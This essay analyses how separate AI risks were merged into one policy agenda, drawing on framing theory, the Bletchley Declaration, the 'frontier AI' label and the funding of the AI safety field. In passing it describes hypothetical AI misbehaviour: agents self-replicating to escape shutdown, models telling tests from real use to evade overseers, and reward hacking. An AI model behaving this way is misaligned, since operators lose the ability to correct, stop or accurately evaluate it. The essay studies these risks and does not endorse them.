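# How separate AI risks came to be framed as one policy problem

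## What it takes for separate risks to become one policy problem

Public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) covers dangers with different causes. A chatbot may help a poisoner choose a toxin. A hospital's diagnostic system may fail on patients who differ from those in its training data. An AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, may keep acting after its operators try to stop it. Police and toxicologists deal with poisoning, engineers and medical regulators deal with hospital failures, and a small field of computer science studies how people could keep control of advanced systems. Yet officials often discuss these dangers together. One sentence of the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at a summit in Britain in November 2023, covers both intentional misuse of the most capable models and unintended problems of control.

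Consolidation is the process by which people come to name, discuss and act on separate risks as one policy problem. Risks that involve the same technology do not always consolidate. Electricity can start a house fire, light an illegal cannabis farm and fail during a heatwave, but governments assign these problems to different offices. Political scientists and sociologists have studied how consolidation happens in other fields, especially environmental policy, and their concepts make it possible to ask how far it has happened with AI and who brought it about.

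### Four kinds of risk

Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of realistic fake audio or video used in automated phishing. An accident is harm from an AI system that fails or behaves in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and hits someone. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, as would happen if an agent copied itself to outside computers before its operators could shut it down.

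Structural risk is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, with no single misuser or malfunction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate it mainly with nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track missiles and submarines, a state might fear losing that ability and escalate early in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve any AI system.

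The borders between these types are partly a matter of choice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not treat loss of control as a separate type, and it would count as an accident under their broad definition. One reason to separate the two is that an operator can usually end an ordinary malfunction by switching the machine off. The types also do not match the familiar division between present harms and future catastrophes. Phishing is misuse, accidental bias in an algorithm is an accident, and job loss is structural, so present harms fall under three of the four types.

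The expertise and the remedy differ for each type of risk. People who worry about misuse look to fields such as biotechnology, where researchers have long handled knowledge that can be used to heal or to kill, and they want to change a malicious person's motives or access. People who worry about accidents turn to machine learning scientists and engineers, and want more careful design. For structural risks, Zwetsloot and Dafoe would bring in social scientists and historians, because they think the danger would often be much the same even if any one person behaved better. Given these differences, a single policy for all three is far from the obvious outcome.

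### Streams, frames and threats

A policy agenda is the set of problems to which officials are paying serious attention at a given time. Most problems never reach it. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon explained which ones do by describing three partly independent streams of activity. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem that calls for government action, often because of statistics, poor results from an existing programme or a sudden event that draws attention to it (a focusing event). In the policy stream, loose networks of specialists develop solutions and drop those that look unworkable, too costly or contrary to prevailing values. The political stream consists of public opinion, interest group activity and the make-up of the government. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised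 problem, a ready solution and political will coincide. Policy entrepreneurs, people who put their time and reputation behind a proposal, try to join the streams before the window closes. Schiff (2023) applies this theory to American AI policy in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*.

Kingdon's account suggests how risks could merge into one policy problem even if nobody thought they were alike. Specialists often have a solution before they have chosen a problem for it, so an official who already favours a policy instrument (such as an audit duty, a ban or a subsidy) can cite several risks to support it. Policy windows are also short, so a campaigner whose own risk draws little notice has a reason to attach it to one that has just made the news.

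Research on framing examines how people make such attachments. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that covers what the problem is, who or what causes it and what people should do about it. In 1986 the sociologist David Snow and colleagues introduced the term frame bridging for linking previously unconnected issues. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) defines it more exactly as linking frames that are ideologically congruent but structurally unconnected. Benford and Snow suspect that it is among the most common framing strategies, though few researchers had studied it systematically. One of their examples comes from West Germany in the late 1980s, where campaigners against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund linked their frames with those of peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups. Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht, who studied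 that mobilisation and one other, proposed that a frame can reach more groups if it covers more problems, provided that people can see a plausible connection between them. Two campaigns are limited evidence for a general law, but the condition matters for AI because people disagree about whether the connection between its risks is plausible.

A broad framing can also divide a movement. Benford and Snow cite movements that took on additional issues and then quarrelled over ideological purity, efficiency and turf. People who agree that a problem exists may still disagree about who or what is to blame. In the 1980s nuclear disarmament movement, peace groups fought bitterly over whether the threat came from runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or one or both of the superpowers.

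In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde define securitisation as presenting an issue as an existential threat to something valuable, typically a state or a nation, in order to justify secrecy, emergency powers or other steps outside the ordinary rules of politics. It succeeds only when the audience that matters accepts the claim. The theory leaves aside whether the threat is real. Feindt and Oels (2005) make a related point about the environment in *Does discourse matter?*, arguing that how people describe a problem shapes whether and how governments deal with it, so that climate change, for instance, can end up as a security issue. In AI policy, a claim about survival would join some risks more easily than others. It would cover a plague that terrorists design with a chatbot and an agent that nobody can stop, but not a biased hiring program,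 however many people it keeps out of work.

### Storylines, and the case of acid rain

The Dutch political scientist Maarten Hajer uses the term "storyline" for a short shared account that lets people in a policy dispute speak of one problem despite their different concerns. The actors who use the same storyline form a discourse coalition, whether or not they share interests or work together. Smith and Kern (2007), in *The transitions discourse in the ecological modernisation of the Netherlands*, stress that these actors need not mean the same thing by the storyline, and that political coalitions could hardly form without this room for interpretation. Members come and go while the storyline stays in use. Some join for tactical reasons, and joining sometimes changes how they see their own interests.

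Sociologists describe frame bridging as deliberate work by campaigners, but a discourse coalition can include people who have never met and who would dislike each other's aims. Two organisations' use of the same phrases is therefore poor evidence of a joint plan, a common funder or a common interest. Anyone who alleges one of these when arguing about who drove a change in policy needs separate proof of it.

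Hajer developed these ideas largely by studying the European controversy over acid rain. Susan Owens recalls in the British Academy's *Lessons from the History of UK Environmental Policy* (2022) that people had earlier lived with gross pollution and even seen it as a sign of prosperity. Different groups complained about different effects. Sulphur dioxide in city air was a public health question, and the World Health Organization has recommended guidelines on it since 1979, according to the European Environment Agency. Anglers and biologists worried about dead fish, and foresters worried about dying trees. Power companies had often reduced the smoke near their plants by building taller chimneys, which sent the sulphur dioxide further downwind.

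The scientist Svante Odén made the connection public in October 1967 with an alarming article in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*. IVL, the Swedish environmental research institute, credits him with both discovering the problem and making people aware of it. The Swedish government reacted so fast that the matter had international attention within weeks. In the simple storyline that developed, coal-fired power stations give off sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, the wind carries these across borders, and they come down as acid that kills fish and trees, so the countries that burn the coal should cut their emissions. A fisherman in Norway and a forester in Bavaria could both repeat this storyline without knowing much about each other's problem.

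In *Diskurzuselemzés és a szakpolitikák vizsgálata*, the Hungarian translation of a 2002 article, Hajer explains how the way people account for an event can make it a political problem. People who attribute a stand of dead trees to drought, cold or wind see a natural event, while those who speak of acid rain see victims of pollution. For the second group, the dead trees are a political problem, with someone to blame and a remedy to argue over.

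The British government, for one, stubbornly denied that emissions from its power stations caused damage abroad. In *Acid rain in Great Britain*, Hajer (1995) recounts these denials, the government's appeals to scientific uncertainty, and the label it earned, "the dirty man of Europe". Even so, the government was arguing about the connection that the storyline had made between British emissions and foreign damage. In *Acid Rain*, Hajer (2020) calls the issue an emblem, meaning that people understood environmental problems in general through this one, and regards the controversy as also a renegotiation of how governments make environmental policy.

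Part of the storyline turned out to be wrong. A report for the Makt- og demokratiutredningen, a Norwegian inquiry into power and democracy, describes forest death from acid rain as an illusion, but one that was crucial to the breakthrough behind a 1985 international agreement on cross-border air pollution. Nobody seriously tried to overturn the agreement once the error came out, because there were other good reasons to keep it. According to *Catastrophe as a matter of choice* (1996), a Times Higher Education review of Hajer's main book on the subject, acid rain was no longer seen as the worst environmental problem after about 1986, when more global issues such as the greenhouse effect became prominent. The error did not discredit the case for cutting sulphur, but it shows that a storyline can succeed politically with a false belief in it. Its success is therefore little evidence that each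 of the harms really has the cause the storyline gives it.

Hajer also proposed two criteria for judging how influential a discourse has become. *Impending doom or unnecessary panic?*, a study of acidic water from abandoned gold mines near Johannesburg, uses both. The first, discourse structuration, is met when a discourse dominates how a community, such as the officials in one field, sees the world. The second, discourse institutionalisation, is met when the discourse has solidified in institutional arrangements. A storyline is dominant only if it meets both criteria, and it can meet the first while falling well short of the second. In 2001 the Dutch government wrote a new language of "transitions" into its national environmental plan and committed to rebuilding whole systems of production and consumption by 2030. Smith and Kern, who drew on 27 interviews, found only limited success in turning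 this language into procedures for structural change in energy policy.

### When an agenda has formed

A policy venue is a place where people debate or make policy, such as a parliament, a consultation, a summit or the press. In a young field, people in different venues tend to talk past one another. The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described how interest groups and campaigners, each with a favourite problem and solution, seek out the venue that suits them best. Members of parliament may then discuss AI and jobs, with training subsidies as the solution, while newspapers cover AI and discrimination and quote people who want bans.

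Over time, it becomes hard to keep issues separate because officials have little attention to spare, participants imitate one another, and a group that wants to be heard has to respond to issues that others have raised. An agenda has formed when people in different venues link the same issues to the same policy instruments. Political scientists have since applied this test to German debates about AI.

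People can share a policy agenda without agreeing on what to do. If ministers, companies and campaigners all argue over whether the state should license powerful models to prevent misuse, they share an agenda even if half of them want no licences.

Four observable signs of consolidation follow from this literature:

1. People in different venues list the same risks together.
2. They attach the same instruments to those risks.
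3. Governments charge public bodies with handling them.
4. Binding rules cover them.

Frame bridging and a common storyline would show up in documents as joint lists of risks. A joint list in a single communiqué is weak evidence, since diplomats can always add another delegation's concern. The same list in a parliament, a consultation and the press is much stronger evidence. Shared instruments correspond to Kingdon's joining of problems with solutions, but they have to be fairly specific. Almost everyone will recommend more research on almost any risk, whereas a duty to test models both for help with weapons and for resistance to shutdown would tie misuse and loss of control to one tool.

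Public bodies and binding rules are forms of what Hajer called institutionalisation. A public body's mandate and its staff's actual work are better evidence than its name, which a minister can change in a day. A binding rule is one that somebody can enforce, which excludes voluntary pledges. Even a strict law against sexual deepfakes does not consolidate separate risks, because it covers only one form of misuse. All four signs come in degrees and can appear in any order. For example, a legislature could regulate several risks in one act while newspapers still treated them as unrelated.

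Press coverage, hearings, summit speeches and the share of people who tell pollsters they are worried can all rise without any change in policy, so attention alone is not one of the four. Schiff examined 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020 and found striking attention to ethics, especially in broad statements of purpose. But most of the specific problems and solutions in them were conventional for technology policy, such as research funding, military and security needs, access to data and a larger skilled workforce. Privacy fared better than inequality. Schiff tentatively suggests that this was because privacy seemed to have technical fixes, while a serious attempt to reduce inequality might have hindered innovation.

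## The case that the risks belong together

People who treat misuse and loss of control as one problem give a technical reason. Training a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, gives it many skills at once, including some that nobody wanted or foresaw. Each skill can serve good or bad ends. Suppose a model becomes good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. A criminal could use it to break into a hospital's records. If training had also left the model with a goal its developers did not intend, it could use the same skill to escape from the computers it runs on. The criminal and the unintended goal are separate problems, but neither would matter much if the model were bad at hacking, so a developer who tests for that skill learns something about both.

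*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest version of this common-cause argument. Its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and non-profit groups. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, deception, help with weapons, long-range planning and self-proliferation, which is the ability to escape, earn money and run more copies of itself. It calls on developers to find out whether a model is able to cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths, and whether it is inclined to. Whether it is inclined to depends on alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

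"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" proposes a rule of thumb that a model counts as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. A developer who follows this rule can choose precautions without deciding whether terrorists or runaway systems are the more likely threat. Some capabilities, however, matter much more for one threat than the other. For example, the ability to tell a test from real use would help a system evade its overseers a lot, but it is of little use to an attacker.

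### How the list grew

Earlier texts deliberately kept the risks apart. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote only about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. They explained five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean, or switch off its own vision so that it no longer finds any mess. It might throw away someone's phone because it cannot ask about every object, try out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or carry habits that are safe in an office onto a factory floor. Misuse gets one line near the end, as "abuse", in a list of neighbouring topics that also includes privacy and fairness. Amodei and colleagues also avoided scenarios about superintelligent machines, because they thought practical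 examples made the discussion more precise. Even this narrow category has had critics. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), for example, compares three of the problems with real cases to find what the technical definitions leave out.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) also separates deliberate misuse from unintended harm, but it addresses the misuse. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and covers only deliberate attempts to undermine someone else's security. It sorts these threats into digital security (automated hacking), physical security (swarms of small drones) and political security (surveillance and targeted propaganda). It treats unintended harm as the subject of a separate literature on AI safety. It also leaves out mass unemployment and competitive races that lower safety standards, though it calls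 such threats urgent. Many of its proposed remedies come from computer security, such as hiring friendly attackers to probe a system. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both this report and the 2016 paper, so ignorance of the other topic does not explain the separation.

By 2019 most people in the field divided AI risks into misuse and accidents, according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who objected that anyone looking for a misuser or a malfunction sees only the last step before the harm. They cite the argument, which historians still debate, that railways helped cause the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant states had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Such structural pressure can also produce other kinds of risk. The American defence official Robert Work knew that autonomous weapons carried a serious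 risk of accidents, but he could imagine his country adopting them if its adversaries gained an advantage by using them. If competition can cause accidents, it is hard to study either on its own.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, put everything into one list. They name four sources of catastrophe:

- malicious use
- an AI race between companies or states
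- organisational failures that lead to accidents
- "rogue AIs" that people cannot control

They also argue that these risks feed one another. A company in a hurry might cut spending on security, allowing its system to leak to someone with bad intentions. Or a research team under pressure might mistake progress in capability for progress in safety, then lose control of what it has built. They conclude that working to prevent extinction while ignoring lesser harms makes no practical sense. Their chains of events are plausible but hypothetical, and they don't show how often one risk leads to another.

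The plain list is itself persuasive, because each of the four risks gets a chapter with the same parts (illustrative stories, suggestions and a vision of success), which makes them look like four versions of one thing. The suggestions differ a good deal. For malicious use, they include better biosecurity and legal liability; for the AI race, international coordination; and for organisations, audits. For rogue AIs, they are largely technical research.

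### "Frontier AI" as a container

Since 2023 the shared source of the risks has usually been called "frontier AI". The phrase was already in use before then, with a different meaning. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on its history, gives examples from 2018, several from Chinese news sources, in which it simply means AI at the cutting edge. In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues still used "frontier" loosely, for models that roughly match or exceed the best existing ones and differ from others in scale, design or abilities, so a frontier model in this sense could be harmless.

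In July of that year, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models whose capabilities could put public safety at severe risk. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include enabling a non-expert to make a chemical weapon and evading human control, and the definition covers harm from both misuse and accidents. With this definition, a legislator could regulate one kind of product and address several kinds of harm. Seven people co-wrote both this paper and the May paper, so the two are not independent evidence that the risks belong together.

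The term's scope matches the common-cause argument more closely than it matches the size of the harm. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how researchers in 2022 altered a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and within six hours it generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues would exclude such a system, however deadly, because it is narrow. Its makers can foresee the harm, so more targeted rules may suit it better.

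The term spread quickly. Later in July OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, and by September the British government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, said that OpenAI had coined the term. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, asked for a source and pointed to the July paper as the earliest proper definition. Only four of the paper's 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, though those four included two of the six lead authors.

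*What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the word "frontier" is well received in Washington, at least among Democrats, although one person associated it with American colonial expansion. The word is also vague. Commenters on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) found the various terms for advanced AI confusing, and LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that a law on frontier models would have an unacceptably uncertain scope unless it defined them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) now applies "frontier AI" to agents, groups of agents and robots as well as models. Lawyers have reason to dislike this vagueness, but it helps a discourse coalition to form, because a minister who worries about bioweapons and a researcher who worries about runaway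 agents can both endorse "frontier AI safety".

### Pandemics and nuclear war

Comparing AI risks with other disasters groups them by size, regardless of their causes. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit directed by Dan Hendrycks, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

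The sentence leaves out how extinction would happen, so someone who feared an engineered plague could sign it alongside someone who feared a machine that nobody could stop. In the preamble, which DW quoted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote that there was a "broad spectrum" of urgent risks and that it was difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones.

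In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?*. Bareis and his colleagues, who are critics of the idea, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found a fragmented debate with many bold claims, often with little support. Their finding is about research on machines beyond human control, and is little evidence of whether a chatbot can help someone make a weapon. A general statement about extinction gives both fears the same standing, even if the evidence for one is much better.

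The comparison's implications for remedies are less clear. Hendrycks pointed out in the press release that countries had successfully cooperated to reduce nuclear risks. But AI models are harder to monitor than warheads or uranium, because anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them. Pandemics are a better parallel for the case that different dangers belong together. An outbreak may start with an infected animal, a laboratory leak or a deliberate attack, and early detection, vaccines and hospital beds help in every case.

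### The sentence in the Bletchley Declaration

At the summit Britain hosted in November 2023, governments treated the risks together in a shared text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Almost every phrase in its 19-word key sentence makes it easier for countries with different worries to agree.

The Bletchley Declaration says that "substantial risks may arise", which does not commit its signatories to a probability or a date. This wording suited the delegates, who viewed existing systems as "relatively easily controlled", according to Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*.

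The next phrase is "potential intentional misuse", but the drafters did not name a culprit. According to Frank, the discussion of cybersecurity seemed to deal only with non-state attackers, while many specialists in Washington were worried about China, which was at the summit. A phrase about state hackers would have been much harder for everyone to accept.

The text then joins misuse to control with only the word "or". This makes both sources of substantial risk, and no government has to say which is worse or whether one leads to the other. "Unintended issues of control" is also much milder than "loss of control". It could cover ordinary accidents, such as a customer-service bot ignoring its instructions, as well as a system that nobody can switch off.

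The last phrase, "relating to alignment with human intent", comes from technical research and doesn't specify whose intent matters. A model that helps a terrorist is aligned with its user's intent but not with society's, so misuse counts as a failure of alignment only if society's intent is the standard.

In the next sentence, the signatories attribute these issues in part to a common cause, capabilities that people do not fully understand and therefore find hard to predict. They later trace potentially catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional", to the models' most significant capabilities, and they give developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. The text thus has all three parts of a frame: a problem, a cause and a remedy. In an earlier paragraph, the signatories call the issues of bias, privacy and fairness critically important,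 but their only agenda for action concerns frontier risk.

On the summit's second day, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives from companies including OpenAI, Meta and Mistral AI to discuss cooperation on testing. China had endorsed the joint description of the risks in the Bletchley Declaration, but the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants.

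### From a shared source to a shared remedy

Risks with a shared source may still need separate remedies. A waterworks that stores chlorine, for example, risks both a leak and theft by a poisoner. A fence helps only against theft and a new valve only against leaks, while storing less chlorine reduces both dangers. The common-cause argument therefore also requires that people can act effectively at some point before the paths to harm divide, and that doing so makes neither danger worse. With AI, that would mean acting on the model's capabilities and the access that people and programs have to them.

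Tests for dangerous capabilities fit this premise well. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper about agents that may help malicious users, describes Phuong and colleagues' tests of Google's Gemini models for skills that included persuasion, hacking, self-proliferation and help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It also cites work by Pan and colleagues in which 11 of 32 systems could already replicate themselves. That result doesn't show that the systems are inclined to replicate, but it means worries about control no longer rest on forecasts alone. Shevlane and colleagues would let a bad enough test result delay training or stop a release, and either step would help protect against whichever danger the developer had in mind.

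Several other safeguards serve both purposes at least in part. Strong security around a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) keeps thieves out and makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Monitoring after release can reveal a criminal's requests or an agent's strange behaviour. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international off-switch for rogue systems. They point out that it would require checks on who is using AI, and that these checks would also help against other risks.

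Many measures block only one path to harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes preventing misuse by blocking bad actors' access to dangerous capabilities. Developers secure the weights, train the model to withhold dangerous help and add protections to the system through which people use it. They use capability tests to decide whether such measures are necessary and simulated attacks to check whether they are sufficient. But screening customers would not stop a misaligned model inside its developer's own network, where the users are employees with authorized access.

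Some aims even conflict. A model that carried out every instruction would be easy to control but very useful to criminals. Shevlane and colleagues avoid the conflict by counting resistance to malicious users as part of alignment. That makes the vocabulary consistent, but developers still have to teach a model when to disobey without teaching it to resist legitimate correction.

If a developer uses the same tests to assess misuse and loss of control, a flaw in those tests can also make the developer wrong about both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments initiated at Bletchley, reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed.

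The common-cause argument covers only some accidents. A hospital system that misreads unusual patients does harm because it is not capable enough, and a more capable one might do less harm. In reward hacking, a system satisfies the letter of its goal by a trick, as the cleaning robot does when it switches off its vision. This problem may instead get worse as systems become more capable. Amodei and colleagues thought that an agent might need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward dangerously. Shevlane and colleagues leave incompetent models out of their scheme because existing tests of accuracy suit such models better. They also leave out structural risks, which depend heavily on conditions outside the model. The argument is therefore strong for misuse and loss of control, weaker for accidents in general and weakest for structural risk.

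Risks can be grouped together and still be handled differently. The World Internet Conference report puts five areas of risk, from crime to catastrophe, under "frontier AI" and recommends different treatment according to urgency and consequences. It calls for rapid containment of frequent harms that spread quickly, long-term monitoring of gradual effects, and tests and shutdown options before release where damage might be irreversible. The shared parts of its approach are mostly procedures, such as comparable evaluations and common incident reporting.

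Bengio and colleagues cover only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, citing the Bletchley Declaration to explain this focus, and they divide these risks into three categories. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include both unreliable systems and loss of control, and systemic risks include effects on labour markets and human autonomy. The 2025 edition also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which Bengio and colleagues now leave to other assessments, such as the work of a United Nations scientific panel.

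According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the scientists regard the usefulness and risk of general-purpose AI as closely linked, so that large gains in performance amplify potential risks. This is close to the common-cause argument and helps explain which risks are on the list. However, grouping risks together does not show how to address them. Unreliable systems and loss of control share a heading, although greater capability may make systems more reliable while worsening the risk of losing control. Similarly, a test for dangerous capabilities would be of little help to a government that wanted to protect workers from job losses.

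## The view that a funded research community built the agenda

Some sociologists explain how concern about AI catastrophe spread by looking at the people who voiced it, who paid them and where they took jobs. In their account, a small community that feared human extinction grew into a research field, and its members took their ideas into AI companies, universities and governments.

### Three ideas and four practices

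Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues give a detailed version of this account in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and analysed the AI safety community's research. They conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They deliberately leave out parallel groups, such as AI ethics researchers, so the study can show how this community works but not that it had more influence than others.

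Ahmed and colleagues trace three ideas that brought these groups together. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each dollar or hour. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse. AI safety, as they use the term, is a promised way to deploy advanced AI while reducing its most serious risks.

Longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, rests partly on calculations of expected lives saved. If a trillion people might live in the future, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives on average. The result is the same whatever would cause the extinction, so people who accept it have a reason to care about both misuse and loss of control, and less reason to put present harms first.

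According to Ahmed and colleagues, four practices sustain the community: online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Each also helps explain how separate worries could come to be treated as one policy problem.

Forums and career advice bring together people who worry about different AI risks. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, discovers the forums, decides to work on AI risk and ends up building language models at a technology company. The student does not have to choose between misuse and loss of control, because the same friends and advisers discuss both.

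Forecasters can compare risks as different as a plague and an escaped AI agent by estimating the probability of each by a given date, such as 2040. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object that such estimates are personal judgements about unprecedented events, unlike the observed odds of a coin toss.

Research papers supply terms, such as "dangerous capabilities", that cover both misuse and loss of control. These terms can spread before outsiders examine them. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that some researchers publish mainly, or at least first, on the web forum LessWrong.

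A prize lets its sponsor choose the question. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about the future of AI or helped a panel of expert forecasters. Even entrants who thought the assumptions were wrong had to write about them. FTX then went bankrupt, and an update to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* advised entrants to send their work to a 2023 contest run by another funder, Open Philanthropy.

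### How donors group problems

Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, compare effective altruism's work on tropical diseases, laboratory-grown meat and AI safety. For the AI case, they drew on 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 and 15 later ones. The first 46 were with people in effective altruism, existential risk studies and transhumanism, which aims to change the human condition through technology. They call the rankings, forecasts and estimates that donors use to compare causes "metric work". The usual criteria are how important a problem is, how much anyone can do about it and how little others are already doing.

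The grouping of neglected tropical diseases is a useful parallel with AI. The World Health Organization lists 20 of these diseases, including dengue fever and leprosy, which share no biological mechanism. The label dates from the early 2000s, when it helped attract donors who were focused on HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. An effective altruist researcher later added those three diseases to the group, arguing that they were underfunded too. Both groupings helped guide funding, and people could use either without believing that the diseases had a common cause.

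With AI safety, donors also had to create the expertise they wanted to fund. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early group concerned with superhuman AI. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky later led, changed course in 2015 after what it called a "shallow investigation". It talked informally with researchers and investors who had already publicly warned about AI, so it was likely to hear support for their concern. Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. Between 2016 and 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the institute $14 million.

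The same interviews are evidence against a single plan. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired the movement, had reservations about putting existential risk ahead of poverty. A researcher at Open Philanthropy described tension between leaders who favoured work on existential risk and the rest of the community. Another interviewee, who gave mostly to malaria charities, called the very large expected values "magic numbers". Taillandier and colleagues attribute the movement's changing priorities to struggles between people with conflicting moral and economic expectations.

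### Grants and fellowships

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former journalist. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the couple gave $1 million about a decade ago to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, and $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017. The largest share of their giving has gone to global health.

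Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) credits the organisation with having "jumpstarted" AI safety from 2015. It reports that the organisation's grants for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. One early grant, of $250,000 in 2019, went to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, some of them at large AI companies and government institutes. A funder has an interest in describing its own success, but the growth of MATS closely fits the sociologists' account.

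The broadest recent estimate is in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest in which many of the numbers are best guesses. It estimates that Coefficient gave about $400 million to AI safety, a broader category than technical research, in 2025 and forecasts $1 billion for 2026. Its entries for all listed funders total roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting. Small grants also matter. The Long-Term Future Fund, which is now closing, has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The average grant was about $43,000, enough to give a newcomer time to do research.

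Much of this money appears to have come after the Bletchley summit. Müller and Spielkamp cite a 2023 estimate that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. If that estimate and the one for 2025 are roughly right, Coefficient gave more in 2025 alone than in all the years up to the 2023 estimate. So if funding helped put the risks on the agenda in 2023, it was the earlier and smaller grants that did so.

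Policy fellowships are a more direct route into government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies and places them in American public offices and think tanks. Remco Zwetsloot, who co-wrote the 2019 essay on misuse, accidents and structural risk, founded it with Joan Gass. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $2.9 million in seed funding from Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. Horizon's early 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate*, reports more than 80 full-time placements since 2022, including in Congress and the White House, and plans for 35 more in 2026. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) puts the number of fellows and alumni at over 100 by July 2026. Training biotechnology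 and AI specialists together gives people who worry about engineered pandemics and people who worry about uncontrollable systems shared contacts.

The fellows' influence is harder to show. Müller and Spielkamp point to an Open Philanthropy fellowship that placed someone with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy, and they take this as proof of a direct channel of influence. The placement shows access, but proving influence would require an example of something Heinrich did because of the fellow, and they give none. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) notes that the senators' May 2024 roadmap made headlines for its focus on innovation, but still sees the community's influence in the roadmap's section on safeguarding against AI risks.

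### Who leads the debate

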